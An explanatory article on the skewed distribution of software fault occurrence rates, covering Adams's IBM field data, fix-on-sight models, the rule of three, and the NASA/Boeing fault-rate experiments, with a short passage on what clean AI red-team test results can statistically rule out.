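# How often each software fault causes a failure: the skewed distribution of fault rates, and whether AI misbehaviour shares it

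## What a fault's occurrence rate is and why its spread matters

*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) defines a program's reliability as the probability that it runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Statistical models of reliability date from the early 1970s. One of the first, by Jelinski and Moranda, assumed that every fault in a program causes failures equally often. But later measurements showed that in large programs a few faults cause a large share of the failures, while many others cause failures so rarely that a typical user never encounters them. In the field data that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure for a single user once in 5,000 years.

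### Faults, failures and rates

A *fault* is a flaw in a program that a correction would remove. It is also called a bug, a defect or, in some older reports, an error. A *failure* is one occasion on which the program does the wrong thing. One fault can cause thousands of failures or never cause one. *An Experiment in Software Reliability* (Dunham and Lauterbach, 1988), a study for NASA, defines a failure as an output that disagrees with the correct one, a fix as the smallest change to the code that corrects the output, and a fault as the flaw that the fix removes. Counting faults still takes care. Earlier work on one of the study's radar-tracking programs had listed 20 faults, but Dunham and Lauterbach ended with 17 because three of the fixes were for flaws that did not exist.

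The *occurrence rate* of a fault is how often it causes a failure per unit of use, such as a year of running, an execution or a query. The *mean time to failure* (MTTF) is one divided by the rate, so a fault with a rate of 0.1 a year has an MTTF of ten years. Both terms also apply to a whole program. The rate doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. Lyu grades failures by their consequences as catastrophic, major or minor, and a rare failure can belong to any grade.

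A fault's rate depends on the program's *usage profile*, the distribution of inputs the program receives. *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) derives the rate from this profile. If an input drawn from the profile has probability p of triggering a wrong output through a particular fault, that fault causes a failure once in 1/p executions on average. The rate therefore depends both on how many inputs trigger the fault and on how often users supply them. A fault in the display of Arabic text has a rate of zero in an office where nobody reads Arabic, but the same fault may have a high rate in Cairo.

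*Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar measure, the "size" of a fault, which is the number of inputs that would eventually pass through it if nobody fixed it. A fault near the start of a program, on a path that all inputs share, is larger than one on a side branch that few inputs reach. The program's reliability therefore depends on the total size of its remaining faults, and a count of them can be misleading.

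### Concentration in a few files

Software engineers often cite another kind of concentration, the rule of thumb that 20% of a program's files hold 80% of its faults. Good evidence supports something like it. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) compared three studies of telecommunications software, including its own. In all three, the worst 20% of modules (self-contained units of code) held between 60% and 80% of the faults that testers found before release. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) examined 16 open-source projects and found that on average only 16–17% of modules had any identified fault, and most of those had just one.

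These counts of faults per module don't measure how often each fault causes a failure. Galinac Grbac and colleagues removed duplicate trouble reports, so a fault that caused fifty failures was counted once, the same as a fault that caused one. Whether faults are concentrated in a few modules is separate from whether failures are concentrated in a few faults. A program could have all its faults in five files, with each fault causing failures equally often. Another could have one fault in each of a hundred files, with one of those faults causing nine-tenths of the failures.

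The files with the most faults before release do not reliably give the most trouble afterwards. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a 1999 summary of work by Fenton and Ohlsson, reports that in two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults found before release were in modules that revealed almost no faults in operation. The summary relates this to Adams's finding that a small proportion of faults causes most failures. Galinac Grbac and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.88 between earlier and later fault counts across five releases. However, their later counts came from tests at the installation site and included no faults from live operation.

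### Three formulas

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, worked out the mathematics of a program in which each fault has its own rate. Write L for the rate of one fault. While nobody fixes anything, the program's failure rate is the sum over its faults:

program failure rate = sum of L

A given fault has caused at least one failure by time t with probability

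1 − exp(−Lt)

If a random input triggers a fault with probability p, the chance that n independent inputs cause no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to the exponential exp(−pn) when p is small. A fault with a mean time to failure of ten years therefore has about a 10% chance of causing a failure in its first year and about a 63% chance within ten years.

Now suppose that programmers *fix on sight*, removing each fault after the first failure it causes. A fault is still present at time t with probability exp(−Lt), and while present it adds L to the failure rate. Hence

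expected remaining failure rate at time t = sum of L exp(−Lt)

A very frequent fault adds almost nothing to this sum because it has almost certainly been removed already, and a very rare one adds little because its rate is low. A fault whose MTTF equals t contributes the most, about 0.37/t.

According to Miller, the formulas assume that inputs arrive independently from one usage profile, the machine is in the same state for each input, every fix works, and faults do not interact. Dunham and Lauterbach found a pair of faults that did interact. They ran about 1.7 million inputs through a program with the first fault alone, the second alone, and both. The first fault caused 1,607 failures and the second 1,502, a total of 3,109, but the two together caused 5,021. Dunham and Lauterbach could not say how common such pairs are. Lyu, however, treats adding the fault rates as a sound approximation,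 citing a 1979 study by John Musa that found no significant correlation between failures in data from 15 projects.

Fault rates can follow any pattern. Equal rates give the Jelinski–Moranda model, but Dunham and Lauterbach's data are strong evidence against it. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) makes each rate a fixed fraction of the one before, on the ground that engineers find many faults with low rates and few with high ones. Miller doubted that any such pattern could hold for all programs. If the rates in two modules each follow a geometric sequence, the rates in the program that combines them generally do not.

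### Two programs with the same failure rate

Suppose two programs each have 100 faults and fail 10 times a year. In the even program, every fault has a rate of 0.1 failures a year. In the skewed program, one fault causes 9 of the 10 failures and the other 99 together cause the tenth, so each of those 99 has a mean time to failure of 99 years. A user who only counts failures cannot tell the programs apart, since both fail about every five weeks.

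The two programs' failure rates diverge after the first fix. In the even program, the fix lowers the rate from 10 failures a year to 9.9, whichever fault it removes. In the skewed program, the dominant fault causes the first failure nine times out of ten, and removing it lowers the rate from 10 to 1, which raises the MTTF from five weeks to a year. One time in ten, a rare fault causes the first failure, and removing it barely lowers the rate.

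The second and third formulas give the expected course after that, with time in years of use:

| Years of fixing on sight | Even program: failures per year | Even program: faults fixed | Skewed program: failures per year | Skewed program: faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 63 | 0.90 | 11 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 95 | 0.74 | 27 |

One repair accounts for nearly all the improvement in the skewed program. Over the next nine years, programmers fix about nine more of its faults and lower its failure rate by less than a tenth. The even program improves slowly but steadily and becomes more reliable than the skewed one after about 26 years. Once the dominant fault is gone, each further fix in the skewed program prevents about one failure a century. The maintainer must weigh that gain against the cost of the repair and the chance that it introduces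 a new fault.

### Frequent faults come to light first

If two faults have rates L and M, the first causes a failure before the second with probability L/(L + M). In the skewed program, the odds that the dominant fault causes a failure before any particular rare one are 891 to 1. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling, and Chakraborty and colleagues model it by making the chance of finding a fault proportional to its size. The average rate of the faults in the skewed program is 0.1 a year, but the expected rate of the first one found is 8.1 a year.

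Faults tend to surface in a particular order. Dunham and Lauterbach could observe this directly because they tested the same program 100 times from its original state, with new random inputs each time and a fix after each failure. Each combination of fixes made a distinct version of the program. Only 45 of 4,095 possible versions appeared for one program, and 36 of 131,071 for another. If the faults had surfaced in random order, many more versions would have appeared.

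A list of known faults therefore over-represents the frequent ones, so its average rate is too high an estimate for undiscovered faults. The failure record from a single period of use does not correct this bias. Miller showed why by fitting two curves to a made-up failure history of 100 time units. One was a straight line, which meant new faults would keep appearing at a constant rate, and the other flattened over time. The scatter in the data was as large as the gap between the curves, so both would probably have passed a statistical test. For the next 100 units, the straight line predicts 50 new faults and the flattening curve about 27.

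### The number of users

A fault's rate is defined for the use of one copy, but software makers sell many copies. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of use causes about two a year if 10,000 machines run the program continuously. Each owner has a 1 in 5,000 chance of encountering it in a given year, while the maker, who hears from all of them, has an 86% chance of getting a first report within the year. In the formulas, t then stands for the total use of all copies, provided that each fix reaches every copy at once. Having more users doesn't change each fault's share of the failures, but it lets the maker find rare faults sooner.

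Safety engineers have to consider events as rare as one in a billion hours, the rate the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to define "extremely improbable". Miller considered a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying at most ten hours a day for 30 years, or about 100 million hours in total. An event with that rate still has roughly a 10% chance of happening somewhere in the fleet during that time.

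### What a clean test can rule out

Testers who see no failures learn only an upper limit on the failure rate. A program that fails with probability p on each trial passes n independent trials with probability close to exp(−np), which drops to 5% when np reaches 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.61/n. Miller calculated that showing a rate below one failure per billion hours with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 525,000 years.

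The limit applies to the combined failure rate of all the remaining faults. A run of 3,000 clean trials is equally compatible with one fault that causes a failure in one of every 1,000 executions on average and with a thousand faults that each cause a failure in one of every million. The limit also holds only for the usage profile from which the testers drew their trials.

Doctors use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who report operations with zero mortality. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the reasoning to safety tests of AI models, where a trial is a prompt and a failure is a harmful answer. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts without a harmful answer. The public test set AdvBench has 520 prompts,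 which is enough. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would pass about 77% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them.

The calculation also requires n to be the number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers had published, and found that they were based on different kinds of counts. One from OpenAI is based on repeated runs at a single task, while one from Anthropic is based on a number of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply be used as n, and a reported 0% sets no limit on the true rate if the number of trials is missing.

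## Adams's field data on nine IBM products

The maker of a large program keeps issuing fixes after release, and each customer has to decide which to install. Edward Adams studied this decision in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (*IBM Journal of Research and Development*, January 1984). Customers do *preventive service* when they install a fix before the fault has caused them problems, and *corrective service* when they wait until it has. Preventive service avoids some failures, but someone must prepare, distribute and install the fixes, and a fix can introduce new faults. Adams reasoned that the benefit of removing a fault depends on how many failures it would otherwise cause, so he needed the occurrence rates of individual faults.

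### From failure reports to rates

The nine products ran on IBM mainframes between 1975 and 1980, according to Jones (2024), in *Program fault reports are caused by its users*. They included major systems such as the operating system MVS and the database system IMS. Most collections of fault reports lack usage data. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, says Adams had it because IBM charged its customers by machine usage.

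Adams modelled failures as a random process in execution time, in which every fault has its own rate. The rate is simple to estimate for a fault with many reports. If customers run a program for 1,000 machine-years in total and one fault causes 20 failures, its estimated rate is 0.02 failures per machine-year and its MTTF is 50 years. The estimate depends on rediscoveries, which are further reports of a fault already reported, so it can't be made from a list with the duplicates removed.

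The failure rate of a fault with only one report is harder to estimate. In 1,000 machine-years, a fault with an MTTF of 500 years has a 27% chance of causing exactly one failure, and a fault with an MTTF of 5,000 years has a 16% chance, so a single report hardly distinguishes the two. Adams dealt with this by fitting a power-law distribution of rates to the faults as a group. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) reports that Mullen later found that a lognormal distribution fitted the same data better.

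### The eight rate classes

Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by MTTF, from 5,000 years down to 1.58 years. Each class has an MTTF about 3.2 times shorter than the one before it, so two steps make a factor of ten. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reprinted the results for all nine products:

| MTTF for one user (years) | Share of faults, average | Share of faults, lowest and highest product | Share of failures |
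|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 31.2–34.3% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 27.1–28.8% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 17.8–20.4% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 8.7–12.8% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 4.4–6.5% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 1.9–3.2% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.3–1.5% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 0.0–1.1% | 30.0% |

The last column comes from dividing each class's average share of the faults by its MTTF. If 100 faults are split according to the average shares, the 33.4 faults in the class with the longest MTTF together cause 33.4/5,000 = 0.0067 failures a year for one user. The class with the shortest MTTF has only 0.4 faults on average but causes 0.4/1.58 = 0.253 failures a year. All eight classes together cause 0.844, so the class with the longest MTTF accounts for 0.8% of the failures and the class with the shortest for 30%.

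The two classes of faults that cause failures least often contain 61.6% of the faults and cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two that cause them most often contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. Cobb and Mills label the class shares as percentages of failures and elsewhere describe them as percentages of the fixes made. The shares must be of faults, because dividing a share of failures by an MTTF would count the failure rate twice.

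### Fixing 1,000 faults on sight

Suppose a program has 1,000 faults with the average shares in the table. One user then has 8.4 failures a year, or about one every six weeks. Suppose also that programmers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that each fix reaches every copy at once. By the formulas of the previous section, after t years of use, summed over all customers, programmers will on average have fixed n(1 − exp(−t/M)) of the faults in a class of n faults with a mean time to failure (MTTF) of M years. After ten years of this combined use, they will have fixed 8.6 of the ten faults with an MTTF of five years, but only 0.7 of the 334 faults in the class with the longest MTTF.

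| Pooled use (years) | Faults fixed | One user's failures per year | The next fault found would trouble one user once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 4 years |
| 10 | 46 | 3.2 | 24 years |
| 100 | 191 | 1.0 | 170 years |
| 1,000 | 551 | 0.20 | 1,100 years |
| 10,000 | 954 | 0.01 | 4,700 years |

The last column is one divided by the expected rate of the next fault to be discovered. It rises quickly because customers run into the frequent faults first. The first 46 fixes remove 62% of the original failure rate. The next 145 remove another 26%, and the 360 after that remove 10%. An average fix in the first group prevents one failure per user every nine years, compared with one every 430 years for an average fix in the third group.

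Even so, the program keeps getting better, because Adams's rates spread over many levels and there is always a group of moderately rare faults due to appear next. In the earlier example of a skewed program, a single fault caused nearly all the failures, so progress almost stopped once it was removed. With Adams's rates, each tenfold increase in use cuts the failure rate by a factor of three or more. A popular product gets through the early rows quickly, because 1,000 machines running all the time accumulate ten years of use in less than four days and 1,000 years in one year.

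Like Miller's calculation, Bishop and Bloomfield's version assumes stable inputs and faults that do not interact. It also assumes that programmers detect and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure. In practice, programmers do not work that fast. If a repair takes three months to write and distribute, a fault with a high rate goes on causing failures at many sites in the meantime. And if a customer does not report a failure, the software accumulates more use without that failure leading to a fix.

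A stable distribution of inputs is also a strong assumption. In *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), Jones tested programs that process simulated radar tracks. Changing only the distribution of the coordinates raised the failure rate by as much as 3.9 times. If a customer's work changes, a fault could therefore move up a class or two in Adams's table.

### When to install a fix

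Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from removing a relatively small number of high-rate faults, which customers find early in a product's life. For most faults found after the code has had "some hundreds of months of usage", he thought corrective service was better for the typical user.

The 1,000-fault program illustrates the reason for that threshold. After 300 months of pooled use, programmers have fixed about 85 faults and removed three-quarters of the failure rate. The next fault found would cause a given user a failure about once in 53 years. A customer who installs that fix in advance has to do the work and risk a new fault immediately, and will probably replace the machine before the old fault would have caused a failure.

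The maker has to deal with failures across all its customers. With 10,000 machines in use, a fault that causes a failure for each user once in 53 years causes about 190 failures a year. Miranskyy, Davison and Reesor (2011), in *Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery*, write that when many customers rediscover the same fault, support and maintenance teams can become overloaded and customers lose time, which damages the maker's reputation and reduces its sales. The maker may therefore have good reason to write a fix even if most of its customers don't need to install it quickly.

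In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray of Tandem Computers analysed seven months of failures on more than 2,000 of the company's systems, which were designed to keep running when a part failed. He cited a Tandem study that recommended installing a software fix only if the fault was already causing outages. Otherwise, the customer should wait for the next major release and test it carefully before installing it. Gray noted that Adams had reached much the same view because most faults are very unlikely to be rediscovered.

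But the Tandem study also found that a high percentage of outages came from known hardware or software faults whose fixes were available but not yet installed. Gray called the two findings contradictory, since one is a reason to leave the system alone and the other is a reason to change it as soon as possible. He wrote that the consensus was that change was too risky, and that most sites were slow to install changes.

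Adams's distribution partly solves this problem, because the number of times a fault has been reported helps to estimate its rate. Suppose nobody fixes anything in the 1,000-fault program during 100 years of pooled use. A fault reported once in that time can be expected to trouble a user about once in 170 years, and a fault reported three times about once in 43 years. A customer could reasonably install fixes for faults that several other sites have already hit and leave the rest until the next release. The known faults that caused failures at Tandem's customers may well have been frequent ones, though Gray gives no rates for them.

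### Faults introduced by fixes

Cobb and Mills say that Adams traced every failure report for the nine products to its origin and found that in most cases someone had introduced the cause while trying to fix another failure. That is a much stronger claim than the one in Adams's own abstract, which says only that preventive service "can be the cause of additional software problems" through design errors in the fixes. Customers have to weigh that risk, but it doesn't mean that repairs caused most of the failures. Cobb and Mills were promoting Cleanroom engineering, a method in which developers prove their code correct by argument and leave all running of it to a separate team, and they cited Adams as evidence that debugging does harm. The stronger claim helped their case, so their account of Adams is not good evidence for it.

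Other estimates of how often repairs go wrong are lower, but still high. Capers Jones, a writer on software quality, estimated that roughly 7% of repairs contain a new fault, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), a study of large operating systems, found that between 15% and 25% of fixes in the field were incorrect. Almost half of those mistakes caused crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Faults in concurrent code, where several activities run at once and their timing matters, were the hardest to repair, and 39% of the fixes for them were wrong.

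If 20% of fixes introduce a new fault, fixing 1,000 faults introduces about 250 new ones, counting the faults in the fixes for the fixes. Given equal time in use, the new faults could cause most of the failures only if each caused failures, on average, more than four times as often as an original fault. This could happen because programmers repair frequent faults early, in code that everybody runs, and a mistake there may affect everybody, but someone would have to measure the failure rates to find out.

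If even a modest share of fixes introduce new faults, repairing rare faults can cause more failures than it prevents. The average fault in Adams's table causes a failure for a given user once in 118 years. If 7% of fixes introduce a new fault with this average rate, each fix adds one failure per user every 1,700 years. Removing a fault with an MTTF of 50 years is still clearly worthwhile, but removing one with an MTTF of 5,000 years adds about three times as many failures as it prevents. If 20% of fixes are bad, the break-even point drops to an MTTF of about 590 years, and users would have fewer failures if the two rarest classes, which hold 61.6% of the faults, were left unfixed.

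This comparison applies to a customer who installs a fix and then leaves the program alone for years. Repair looks better if the maker also removes new faults as soon as they appear. If many customers install the fix, a new fault frequent enough to do much damage will show up soon after the fix goes out. The old fault, if left in place, would keep causing failures at one site or another for as long as the product lasts. So the case against repairing rare faults is strongest for products with few users and slow updates.

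### Testing by typical use

Cobb and Mills also used Adams's table to compare two ways of choosing tests. In *coverage testing*, the tester studies the code and designs tests that run every path through it. In *usage testing*, the tester draws tests at random from the usage profile and doesn't need to know the code. Cobb and Mills assumed that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. If so, 61.6% of the resulting fixes would remove only 2.9% of the failures. Usage testing finds faults in proportion to the failures they cause, so 53.7% of the first fixes would be for faults in the two most frequent classes.

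From this they calculated that usage testing is 21 times more effective at raising a program's MTTF. They multiplied each class's share of the failures by the rate of a fault in that class and added up the results:

0.008/60 + 0.021/19 + 0.044/6 + 0.079/1.9 + 0.123/0.6 + 0.187/0.19 + 0.237/0.06 + 0.300/0.019 = 20.98

The divisors are the same eight MTTFs, in thousands of months, so the result is a rate, not a ratio. The first fault found by usage testing can be expected to cause about 21 failures per thousand months, or one every four years, which matches the top row of the fix-on-sight table. Comparing the methods requires dividing this rate by the same figure for coverage testing, which is the plain average rate of all the faults, 0.70 per thousand months. The ratio is about 30, so on their own assumptions Cobb and Mills understated the advantage of usage testing.

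However, usage testing's advantage over coverage testing is largest for the first fix and then shrinks, because usage testing removes the faults that give it the advantage. In the 1,000-fault program, after ten years of fixing each fault as soon as it is found, the next fault found by usage testing has about 12 times the rate of one found by coverage testing. After 100 years the factor is 4.5, and after 1,000 years it is 2.

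The comparison also counts fixes rather than the work needed to find the faults. When one copy of the program fails only once a year, a tester who draws inputs from typical use needs about a year of running time to see a failure, unless many copies run at once or the tests run faster than real use. A tester who reads the code can directly test a path that nobody has tried. Cobb and Mills presented usage testing as about 20 times more cost-effective, but Adams's data don't include the cost of either kind of test.

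Adams's table has no column for the severity of failures, so the worst faults could be among the rarest. The two rarest classes would do as much total damage as the two most frequent if their failures were, on average, about 18 times as harmful. The difference can easily be that large when one failure delays a print job and another loses a bank's records. Attackers can also look for a rare fault and trigger it on purpose.

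*Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* supports this reply by arguing that faults that appear only after release may each be improbable and still add up to a significant failure rate, with unpredictable severity. One of its examples is the year-2000 fault in programs that stored years as two digits. Usage testing in the 1980s would seldom have found it, because hardly anyone was yet entering dates from 2000 onward. Its failure rate later rose for every user at about the same time.

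On the other hand, many software failures do little damage, at least in a system built to survive them. Gray guessed that Tandem's 4 million lines of code still held several thousand faults. If there were 4,000, all in Adams's rarest class, they would cause 0.8 failures a year on each system. Yet software brought a Tandem system down only about once in 50 years. Gray's explanation was that most faults left in mature software depend on passing conditions, such as unlucky timing or a full disk. When a second processor takes over and repeats the operation, it usually succeeds, and users may never learn that anything failed.

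### How firm the figures are

The estimate that a third of the faults have an MTTF of 5,000 years is partly an extrapolation. Even after 5,000 years of pooled use, 37% of such faults would not have caused a failure, and Adams could only infer their number from the shape of the curve he fitted. An error in that number would change the shares of faults much more than the shares of failures. If the 5,000-year class had twice as many faults, the two classes that cause failures most often would hold 1.0% of the faults instead of 1.4%, but they would still cause 53% of the failures.

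Cobb and Mills thought it remarkable that nine such different products had nearly the same distribution, and they used this to justify working with the averages. The agreement is closest in the rare classes, and the two rarest together hold between 59% and 63% of the faults in every product. But these classes also have the fewest reports per fault, so their estimates depend mostly on the fitted curve, and fitting the same kind of curve to each product tends to produce similar results.

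The products differ much more in their frequent faults, which the reports measure more directly. The two most frequent classes cause 69% of the failures in the eighth product but only 21% in the ninth. With the same number of faults, the eighth would fail about three times as often as the ninth. Small differences in the last row of the table have large effects because the failure rates there are so high. Cobb and Mills give the average share of faults in the most frequent class as 0.4%, but the plain mean of their nine figures is 0.5%. Using plain means throughout, the two most frequent classes contain 1.6% of the faults and cause 58% of the failures.

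The general pattern holds despite these caveats. Even in the ninth product, the 8% of faults with an MTTF of 50 years or less cause about 70% of the failures. The exact figures of 1.4% and 53.7% are less reliable than their precision implies, and they come from mature 1970s mainframe software used by paying customers.

Later researchers have had few chances to repeat the measurement. Jones calls Adams's data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record usage. More recent collections count downloads, installations or page views. Herraiz, Shihab, Nguyen and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality*, found that none of the earlier defect studies they reviewed had considered how people used the software. They worked with Debian, a free operating system distributed with thousands of programs. Some Debian users let their machines send back a list of what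 they have installed.

Jones reanalysed these data for 14,565 Debian programs and found that the number of reported faults grew roughly as the number of installations to the power 0.3, so a program with ten times as many installations had about twice as many reported faults. A skewed distribution of fault rates would produce such slow growth, because the frequent faults turn up early and extra users add mainly rare ones. But the scatter was huge, and people don't necessarily use every program they install. Jones himself had installed an image-processing package for just one of its commands. Adding counts of regular users from Ubuntu, a related system, made his statistical models fit worse.

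## The NASA and Boeing experiments that measured each fault separately

Adams had only one history of each product, so he had to infer the rates of its rarest faults from a fitted curve. Researchers with a small program can produce as many histories as they like, because they can put the faults back and start again. Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan of Boeing did this for NASA's Langley Research Center, which wanted a credible way to predict the reliability of flight software. *Software reliability* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982) reported tests of six programs. *Software Reliability* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) added six more and retested two of the originals with a different mix of inputs.

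### Testing, fixing and starting again

One programmer wrote each program from a fixed specification, based on a problem that an older, well-used program already solved. The problems included geometry on the Earth's surface for a satellite, a simulation of missile tracking, and sorting points on a plane into clusters. The older program supplied the correct answers. The researchers counted a failure if the new program gave a different output for the same input or if the operating system reported an error.

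A new program first had to compile and pass a few fixed test cases. The researchers then followed these steps:

1. Draw a random input from the problem's usage profile and run the program on it.
2. Repeat until the program fails. Record which fault caused the failure and how many executions have passed since the last one.
3. Correct the fault, check that the program now handles both the fixed tests and the input that made it fail, and resume testing.
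4. End the run when a fault appears that would cost too much to fix, or when the number of executions reaches a preset maximum.
5. Restore the program to its original state, with all its faults, and begin again with new random inputs.

The experimenters made 50 runs of each program. Each fault kept the same identifying number in every run, so they could see how long it took to appear each time.

A single run gives only one waiting time per fault, which is a poor guide to the fault's rate. The only fault found in a program called D4 took 19 executions to appear in the first run, 53 in the second, 223 in the eighth and one in the twenty-sixth. The eighth run alone would give an estimated rate of 0.0045 per execution, and the twenty-sixth alone would give 1. Over all 50 runs, the fault appeared 50 times in 1,519 executions, which gives a rate of 0.033 with a standard error of about 14%.

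This fault's rate can also be calculated from the usage profile. D4 failed when its input was a single point. The researchers' generator picked between one and five clusters, and between one and five points for each cluster, with equal probability. One input in 25 therefore had a single point, which implies a rate of 0.04. The measured rate differs from this by no more than chance would explain.

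Some faults did not appear in every run. To calculate the rate of such a fault, Nagel and colleagues divided the number of runs in which it appeared by the total number of executions during which it was present. Runs in which the fault never appeared still added their executions to the total, which lowered the calculated rate.

A software maker can't collect data like this from customers. Once everyone has installed a fix, the fault causes no more failures, and the maker can't repeat the same years of use with the old version. The rediscoveries that Adams used were somewhat like repeated runs, but they depended on customers' reports, whereas the Boeing researchers' computer checked every output.

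### The measured rates

The table shows the six new programs of 1984. The letter stands for the programmer and the number for the problem.

| Program | Problem and language | Faults seen | Highest rate per execution | Lowest rate per execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Satellite geometry, assembler | 13 | 0.33 | 0.000015 |
| D3 | Satellite geometry, assembler | 15 | 0.47 | 0.000004 |
| D1 | Missile tracking, FORTRAN | 4 | 0.00094 | 0.000003 |
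| E1 | Missile tracking, FORTRAN | 7 | 0.46 | 0.000006 |
| D4 | Clustering, FORTRAN | 1 | 0.033 | – |
| E4 | Clustering, FORTRAN | 1 | 0.18 | – |

The most frequent fault in D3 caused failures more than 100,000 times as often as the rarest. The most frequent fault gave a compass direction the wrong sign and affected nearly half of all inputs. The second most frequent, with a rate of 0.34, came from inadequate checking of the solutions to a quadratic equation. These two faults make up 95% of the sum of the 15 rates. Three more have rates between 0.007 and 0.03. The remaining ten have rates below 0.001 and together account for less than 0.2% of the sum. One of these ten gave a wrong answer for some inputs where all three points had the same longitude.

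Some of the rare faults were left over from incomplete repairs. Seven of the 28 faults the researchers listed for C3 and D3 were fixed by refining an earlier correction, which had apparently missed some cases. Three of these refinements concern a single fault in C3, which made the longitude of an intersection wrong by 360 degrees.

No second fault appeared in D4 during 25,000 further executions or in E4 during 22,000. By the rule of three, any faults left in D4 have a combined rate below about 0.00012 per execution, with 95% confidence. Nagel and colleagues list a tighter bound of 0.000038, which is one divided by the number of executions, but a fault with exactly that rate would have gone undetected 37% of the time. They thought the clustering problem had been too easy for experienced programmers.

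### The log-linear pattern

Each run also shows how the whole program's failure rate falls as faults are fixed. The table gives the probability that the next execution fails, averaged over the runs. The figures for A1, a missile-tracking program from the 1982 study, are as reprinted in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991).

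| Faults fixed | D3 | E1 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.0026 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.061 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.0098 | 0.00076 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.00048 | 0.00077 |
| 6 | 0.0011 | – | – |
| 7 | 0.00033 | – | – |

Nagel and Skrivan found that the logarithm of this failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as the number of fixes rises:

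ln(failure rate after k fixes) ≈ a − bk

Each fix therefore multiplies the failure rate by about the same factor, exp(−b). In most of the programs, b was between 0.5 and 1.5, so a typical fix cut the remaining failure rate by 39% to 78%. The geometric-rate model would produce this pattern if the faults appeared in order of their rates, highest first.

Under this pattern, testing becomes less productive with each fix. If b is 1, each fault takes 2.7 times as many executions to find as the one before it, and fixing it prevents only 37% as many failures. Failures prevented per test execution thus fall by a factor of about seven from one fault to the next. In D3, the first fault took 1.4 executions to find on average, and fixing it prevented about 30 failures per 100 executions. The seventh took about 900 executions to find, and fixing it prevented fewer than one failure per 1,000 executions.

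If all 15 faults had the same rate, the first fix would remove one-fifteenth of the failures and seven fixes would leave 53% of them. In D3, the first fix removed 42% and seven fixes left 0.05%. Nagel and Skrivan concluded that the wide spread of rates invalidated many of the popular reliability models of the time.

Experience seemed to affect a program's starting failure rate more than how steeply the line fell. Programmer D, who had worked for over 20 years, wrote a missile-tracking program that failed about once in 760 executions when testing began. Programmer A, the most junior, wrote A1 for the same problem, and it needed about four fixes to reach that rate. Nagel and colleagues called such conclusions very tentative because each person wrote only one or two programs.

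The straight line fits the data only roughly. In A1 the first two fixes together reduced the failure rate by a factor of 377, and the next three together by a factor of only 3.4. In E1 a single fix reduced the rate by a factor of 80, after the programmer had corrected the basic geometry and only rounding problems and a division by zero remained. Nagel and colleagues used the line to forecast the failure rate after one more fix, starting from 15 partly repaired versions. Only 53% of the forecasts fell within the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate. For E1 after four fixes, the forecast was 0.022 and the observed rate was 0.0007.

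Butler and Finelli nevertheless assumed a perfect fit, to see how far testing could go in the best case. They supposed that A1 handled one input a minute and had to fail less than once in a billion hours. The line fitted to its data implies that programmers would have to remove 17 faults in total, and that finding the last one would take about 22 billion test cases. Running those tests would take 42 years, even at 1,000 times normal speed. A1 may need more fixes than the line implies. If the failure rate kept falling at the pace of the last three fixes, programmers would need about 43 further fixes instead of 12.

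### A different usage profile

A3 and B3 were FORTRAN programs for the satellite problem. In the 1982 study, the researchers drew the three input points uniformly over the sphere. For the retest, they drew more of the points from latitudes near the equator and did not change the code or its faults.

For 12 of the 17 faults in the two programs, the new rate was within a factor of two of the old one, and many of these differences are probably due to chance. But one fault in B3 left some variables without a value when the program skipped a calculation, and its rate fell from 0.081 to 0.013 per execution, a factor of more than six. In A3, the rate of a division by zero rose from 0.0002 to 0.0011.

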